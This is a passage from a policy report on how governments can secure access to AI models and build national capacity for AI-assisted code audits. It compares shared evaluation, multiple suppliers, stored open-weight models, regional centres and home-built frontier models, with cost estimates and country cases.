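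Few other governments have even a contested right to test a foreign model. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that none outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on what it found. If a smaller country passed such a law alone, a developer might stay away, because the country's market would be much smaller than the EU's.

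Neither arrangement gives a country a model for auditing its own systems. A government has to arrange that separately.

### Testing together

Countries can share some of the work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

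The first joint exercise, by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, used Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. All three could run the same model without negotiating for access, and differences between their results showed where their methods differed. A later exercise looked at AI agents. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyber security. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, whose developer had promised to publish its weights.

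Closed models are harder to share. OpenAI's agreement with AISI doesn't entitle Kenya's or Japan's institute to the same version, and AISI can't pass on a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. AISI could share its findings, which would be nearly as informative in Kenya as in Britain because developers generally sell the same underlying model everywhere.

Sharing the tests themselves would let a smaller institute examine a model in its own language or against equipment common in its country's power grid. But every extra copy of a secret range makes a leak more likely, and a leaked range could end up in a developer's training data. The network's members could reduce this risk by running each other's requests on a central range and returning only the results. The smaller institutes would then depend on whichever member hosts the range, though they could repeat at least part of the work themselves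 with open-weight models.

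## Which ways of building national capacity are feasible?

Most countries can afford to run a capable open-weight model on their own machines and hire a small team to audit with it, but almost none can afford to train a frontier model and keep it at the frontier. The table compares six routes. Its figures for domestic servers, evaluation and frontier training are estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski published in August 2026, except the figure for the small audit centre, which is calculated below.

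| Route | Cost | Risk it removes | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantee of access | Diplomatic effort and concessions | Losing access without warning, or waiting behind American users | Another government's willingness to keep its promise |
| Several suppliers | Extra contracts and regular tests | One supplier's failure, or a ban on one model | American law, if all the suppliers are American |
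| Stored open weights on domestic servers | About $2–5 million a year for a small audit centre; tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to serve a whole government | Withdrawal of a model already in use, and foreign access to code | Foreign chips, and developers who may stop publishing weights |
| Shared regional centre | The same, divided among the members | Small states' shortage of money and specialists | The host country and the other members |
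| National evaluation institute | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Having to take developers' claims on trust | Developers' consent to test closed models |
| Training a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars per model in 2026, and $1–3 billion by late 2027 | A foreign developer's refusal to provide a model | Foreign chips and chipmaking machines |

Woodward and Rogoyski present their figures as orders of magnitude, and the few comparable official budgets are consistent with them. In 2025, AISI put its funding at £66 million a year, near the top of their range for an evaluation institute, as expected for one of the world's largest. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a training cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion. The EU originally planned four or five computing centres of about that size, which it calls gigafactories. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*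 (November 2026) reported that the plan had grown to seven centres for about €30 billion, or €4.3 billion each.

### Are promises of access enough?

A government could ask the United States for a standing agreement, like those that secure supplies of energy or weapons. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that it cover published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. An exemption might have helped in June 2026, when the first organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 again were all American. If a list of allied hospitals, banks and cyber agencies had been agreed beforehand, officials could have approved some of those too.

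Countries with something the AI industry needs can bargain for better terms. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recommends that Australia use its minerals and renewable energy as similar leverage and negotiate alongside like-minded countries.

The other side in an access agreement will want something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. If Washington set a similar condition elsewhere, a government might have to stop using Chinese open-weight models, its best fallback if the promised access fell through.

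Satellite navigation is a precedent for how far allies trust such promises. The US military runs GPS, and for years it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. In 2007, the US government announced that its next generation of satellites would lack the feature that degraded the signal. The EU built its own system, Galileo, anyway. Russia revived its system and China built one too, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put at tens of billions of dollars. They argue that countries duplicate such a service even when a friendly country provides it, because "assurances are never fully credible".

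Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is good evidence that a promise alone won't satisfy a country that depends on a service, but it is weaker evidence for building a frontier model. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than fourteen years after EU ministers approved the project, and it is still useful today. A model that took fourteen years to build would be obsolete by the time it was finished, and even a good model falls behind within months. Europeans also still use GPS, and most phones combine signals from both systems. The AI equivalent would be to keep using American models and store an open-weight model at home, which costs far less than a satellite constellation.

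### Several suppliers

A second supplier protects an auditor only from problems that the first one doesn't share. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and there is a further 3% chance that an order stops all American suppliers at once. With one American supplier, the auditor has about an 8% chance of losing service. Adding another American supplier reduces that chance to about 3%, nearly all of it from the order. If the second supplier is instead European and the order doesn't reach it, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

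Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce frontier models, plus an open-weight fallback. Following this literally would mean using one American and one Chinese service, and few governments would want to send their tax agency's code to both. A European service is a more realistic second choice, although its models are weaker. Mistral, a French developer, lets customers choose the region where it processes their data, but warns that limited transfers to subcontractors outside the region may still occur. It also guarantees a level of uptime to customers who pay for priority.

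The US government takes the same precaution. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

### Running open weights at home

A stored model is the only fallback in the table that a country can use on the day a foreign service stops. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the country must hold the weights itself and own enough machines to run them, because a foreign government can shut down a download site or hosting service as easily as it can cut off access to a closed model. They also want operators of critical systems to regularly practise switching to the stored model.

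Hardware is the first obstacle. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. The Little Tech Association, a lobby group for smaller American technology firms, wrote in a July letter that most users will access models of this size through specialised cloud companies, even when the weights are public.

Two newer models need much less. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a compressed version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. Amazon's Ergo needs at least eight B200 chips or four of the larger GB300s, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Amazon Ergo*. Both models have about a trillion parameters but use only around 50 billion for each token. That makes them faster, but the chips must still hold the whole model in memory. Even Ergo's smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes.

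The estimate below shows what a centre that only does audits might cost. It rests on illustrative assumptions:

- A chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, and lasts four years.
- The centre buys twice the minimum number of chips, so that it can keep working through breakdowns.
- It employs ten specialists at $200,000 a year each.
- Power, space and maintenance cost 20% of the hardware's price each year.

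| Model | Minimum chips | Hardware | Staff and running costs per year | Average total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 4 | $0.4 million | $2.1 million | $2.2 million |
| Ergo | 8 | $0.8 million | $2.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | $6.4 million | $3.3 million | $4.9 million |

With the two smaller models, most of the cost is staff. If chips cost twice as much, the Kimi centre would cost about $7.8 million a year, but the Mistral centre would still cost only about $2.4 million. These totals are far below Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate because theirs covers a service for many government departments and infrastructure operators.

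A machine with four chips could be enough for one audit at a time. In the earlier example, the ten passes over a tax agency's 10 million lines of code would use 21 billion tokens. If the machine processes 10,000 tokens a second across many parallel agents, it would finish in 24 days. Specialists would need much longer to check the results.

### The dispute over Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that relies on them depends on decisions by both the Chinese and US governments. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, for example if attackers used one against Chinese targets. In July 2026, reports emerged that the United States was considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models.

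American companies disagreed publicly about the idea. On 22 July, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It argued that a model controlled or operated from an adversary's territory may deserve stricter rules in government and critical systems. It saw no such need when an organisation runs published weights at home and nobody abroad can still control the model, access it remotely or see the data. Two days later, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, Mistral and others issued a joint statement supporting open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models create single points of failure.

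OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published and were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while free Chinese models compete directly with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

A US restriction could make Chinese models harder to obtain, but it couldn't remove one that a foreign government already has. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls then work only if applied at the right chokepoints. American cloud companies and download sites are obvious candidates. A government that stores each good model on release would therefore keep its current ability and lose only the updates.

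Some governments also worry about what a Chinese developer may have built into a model. If auditors run the model on machines with no outside connection, it can't send their code to China. It could still overlook certain flaws or suggest a repair that adds a new one. Using a second model from another country and having a person check every patch would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

### How much do Mistral Large 4 and Ergo change?

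Mistral Large 4 gives governments a credible European alternative for defensive work. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has an index of how well they find, confirm and repair flaws in a codebase. In results Mistral published in October, Large 4 scored 51%, ahead of Kimi K3 at 41% but behind two other Chinese open-weight models at 56% and 57%. Kimi K3.1 Pro was not in the comparison, because its weights came out a few days later.

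Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests but handles legitimate defensive tasks without unnecessary refusals. An auditor should check the second claim on real work.

There is less evidence of Ergo's value for audits. Amazon's benchmark table (2026) covers coding, science and office work but includes no security tests. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65% to 59% on Amazon's private software tasks. On a public test of command-line work, Kimi scored 63%, Ergo 46% and Mistral Large 4 30%. Mistral had reported 41% for its own model on the same test, and the 11-point gap suggests that the test setup affects scores considerably.

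The licences contain restrictions that public bodies may not expect. Cornelißen explains that anyone may use and modify Ergo, but may not deliberately bypass its safeguards. Altered copies without safeguards already circulate, and an auditor who used one would breach the licence. A company that offers Ergo to others as a hosted service needs a separate contract if its group's total revenue reaches $20 million a year. A regional centre serving several governments should settle in advance whether this applies to it. Mistral has a similar condition. A section heading in *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the model's licence as free until the user sells model hosting.

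A European auditor who wants to keep data in Europe has to run Ergo without Amazon's cloud, because Amazon may process requests anywhere in the world even when customers choose Frankfurt or Zurich.

So the objections that good open-weight models are Chinese and need dozens of chips largely don't apply to these two. But both run on Nvidia's chips, so using them still means relying on American hardware. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised Ergo for chips of its own design. The United States has tried to ration hardware before. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped most countries' imports of computing power and exempted eighteen close allies, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main obligations took effect.

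Losing access to chips, however, takes longer to have an effect than losing access to a hosted model. After an export ban, a government can keep using the machines it already owns until they need spare parts or replacement. A centre that needs only four or eight chips can protect itself at little cost by buying a few spares early.

### Sharing a centre, and testing models

Ten countries sharing the Kimi centre in the estimate above would each pay about $490,000 a year, and each would still need people at home who know its systems and can repair them. Sharing makes most sense for things members would otherwise duplicate, such as the harness, scarce specialists, and test copies of industrial equipment that several power companies use. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) likewise concludes from past cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together.

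Countries that pool their resources become dependent on the shared project. Britain helped pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but lost access to its encrypted government signal when it left the EU. The British government studied a national replacement, estimated to cost £3–5 billion, and dropped the plan in 2020. Members of a regional AI centre could avoid a similar loss by agreeing that each keeps a full copy of the weights and the harness. Each should also keep its own findings in its own country.

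The United Arab Emirates financed a supercomputer in India and American companies supplied its chips, so several parties can have leverage over a single facility. Woodward and Rogoyski consider such arrangements a workable middle path if the partners negotiate who governs them.

**An evaluation institute** costs much more than an audit centre because it needs researchers who can build new tests. A small country could leave such tests to AISI and choose a model by comparing a few available ones on its own software, which an audit centre's staff could do in a few weeks. A separate institute becomes worthwhile when a government wants advance warning of new attacks or must advise its own regulators on model safety.

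### Is a home-built frontier model the only real independence?

Supporters of a home-built model rightly point out that all the other routes let someone else withhold the next version. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A country with its own frontier model would also see new capabilities first, set its own safeguards and never have to reveal its code to a foreign company.

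The cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. If a run costs $300 million in 2026, it would cost about $1.05 billion in 2027 and $3.7 billion in 2028, or about $5 billion for all three runs. This excludes failed experiments and most of the staff, who account for a quarter to a half of development costs. If costs grew at the slower rate since 2016, 2.4 times a year, the three runs would still cost about $2.7 billion. A country would also need a data centre, and one that draws a gigawatt costs nearly $40 billion.

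Even that wouldn't bring complete independence. The United States and China rely on foreign suppliers of advanced chipmaking machines or on Taiwanese factories, and national AI programmes elsewhere rely on foreigners much more. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, found that about 70% of the projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. Leicht's criticism, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, is harsher. He considers the pursuit of sovereignty a misjudged reflex that leaves these countries on a "permanent periphery", and would rather they concentrated on governing how people use AI.

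A model somewhat behind the frontier is much easier to build. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years the same result needs about an eighth as much. Mistral trained Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, the computing power for this run would cost about $23 million. The full cost was higher, because this estimate leaves out staff, data, earlier experiments and the further training before the weights were released.

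Building this kind of model is a sensible project for a large economy or a group of countries. The model doesn't match the best closed ones, but building it preserves the skills needed to make another if American and Chinese developers stop publishing theirs. Adapting an existing open-weight model to a country's language or legal system costs single-digit millions.

### Britain, the EU and India

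Britain is pursuing most of the affordable routes. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, £500 million to a unit that backs domestic AI firms, and £1.1 billion to a hardware plan that includes a £750 million supercomputer. A group of British companies is also building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and planned to release it in late 2026.

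Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, so running Kimi K3 on the recommended 64 would use about 1% of them. That is ample hardware for audits, though far too little to train a frontier model, since a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as all of Isambard-AI. But many universities share Isambard-AI for research, which makes it a poor place for a payment system's secret code. A separate secure centre would cost a few million pounds a year, which is very little compared with the other commitments.

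Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because it can't buy continuous access to American models. Its best route is probably a written agreement covering both AISI's tests and British operators' use of the models. AISI's expertise would help Britain negotiate one.

**The EU** has more leverage than Britain because it has a large market, ASML's machines, a legal right to evaluate models, and Mistral. Its weak point is the time and money it is putting into hardware. The €30 billion for all seven gigafactories is slightly less than the cost of one one-gigawatt data centre. The chips will come from abroad, and industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

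EU member states could start audits now, without waiting for the gigafactories, by running Mistral Large 4 on small national servers. ENISA could maintain a common harness and compare results. The gigafactories would matter more for training Large 4's successors, which could keep a European open-weight model within months of the frontier.

**India** puts useful applications ahead of matching the leaders, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, with models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages. In 2024 its government approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion) for a national AI programme, covering several years of computing power, models, training and support for start-ups. That is enough to fund many audit centres, but not to compete at the frontier for long.

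India also depends on very large public identity and payment systems that it designed itself. Foreign vendors have little reason to search the code of these systems, so stored weights and domestic auditors matter more to India than to a country that mostly buys standard products. India's large software workforce is an advantage, though auditors drawn from it would need security training. India would still depend on foreign chips and, for the supercomputer that the UAE financed, on foreign capital.

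### A low-income state with a small response team

A country whose ten-person cyber-response team spends most of its time on incidents can't spare anyone to run an AI server. A list of new vulnerabilities would also be of little use if nobody could repair them. Such a country needs help that doesn't create much extra work.

Regional programmes already provide some of the capacity countries need. In 2024, Singapore opened a cyber response centre for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and pledged up to about $10 million over ten years to run it, or roughly $1 million a year for the whole region. The Organization of American States runs CSIRTAmericas, a network of government response teams, and AfricaCERT connects teams in Africa. These programmes mainly offer warnings, training and joint exercises. Auditing members' software would be a new task, but the programmes already have the contacts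 and some of the trust it requires. A shared team of five auditors, visiting each member in turn, would probably be a better start than a regional data centre.

African governments have also endorsed larger plans. The African Union adopted an AI strategy in 2024, and 54 states endorsed a declaration in 2025 that made computing infrastructure a priority. Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, expects this capacity to take five to ten years to build. Abdillahi also warns that requiring American companies to host their models locally would not prevent another cut-off, because US export law applies to the company and its technology wherever the server is. Chinese suppliers are often cheaper, but switching to them would still leave countries dependent on foreign technology.

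Abdillahi therefore considers collective negotiation the most urgent step. In the 1990s, the EU acted as a bloc against American limits on encryption and secured relief for its members before African states benefited. A joint African request for access would carry more weight than fifty separate ones, although governments may need a long time to agree on it. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* proposes a broader coalition of developing countries with a shared early-warning system, testing partnerships and local audit capacity, but this coalition does not exist yet.

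**Donor-funded audits** could begin sooner. After ransomware attacks led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022, the United States gave it $25 million for cyber security. By the earlier estimate, a twentieth of that sum would pay for two audits of 10 million lines of code each. Donors usually find money more easily after a disaster than before one. A grant should also cover repairs, a retest and training for local staff. Otherwise, the audit report will be more useful to attackers than to the country. The recipient government should hold the results and decide whether the donor may see them, because the donor's intelligence service may also be interested in the findings.

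**Shared evaluation results** cost the country nothing. AISI publishes many of its findings, and a small team can use them to choose a model or judge how urgent a new threat is. But these findings don't cover the country's own land registry. To check the registry, the team could ask a regional partner to run an open-weight model on its code and send back only the findings that specialists have confirmed.

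The case for spending on basic security first is strongest when it comes to building national capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that for a country with few resources, spending on basic protection almost certainly buys more security today than training a model. They also warn that poorly funded organisations with old systems face stronger attackers but can't make use of AI defences. A state without tested backups, a list of its equipment or a routine for installing patches should fix those problems before paying for a search for zero-days.

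But an audit is much cheaper than training a model, so the argument doesn't rule out a small one. A state with $2 million a year for cyber security could spend $1.8 million on backups, updates, replacement equipment and staff, and $200,000 on searching and repairing one system that it wrote itself, such as its payroll. If the audit takes the same effort per line as in the earlier example, searching a payroll system with 2 million lines would cost about $95,000, leaving about $105,000 for repairs. If the team can't finish the repairs within the year, it should use the next year's $200,000 to complete them and postpone the second audit.
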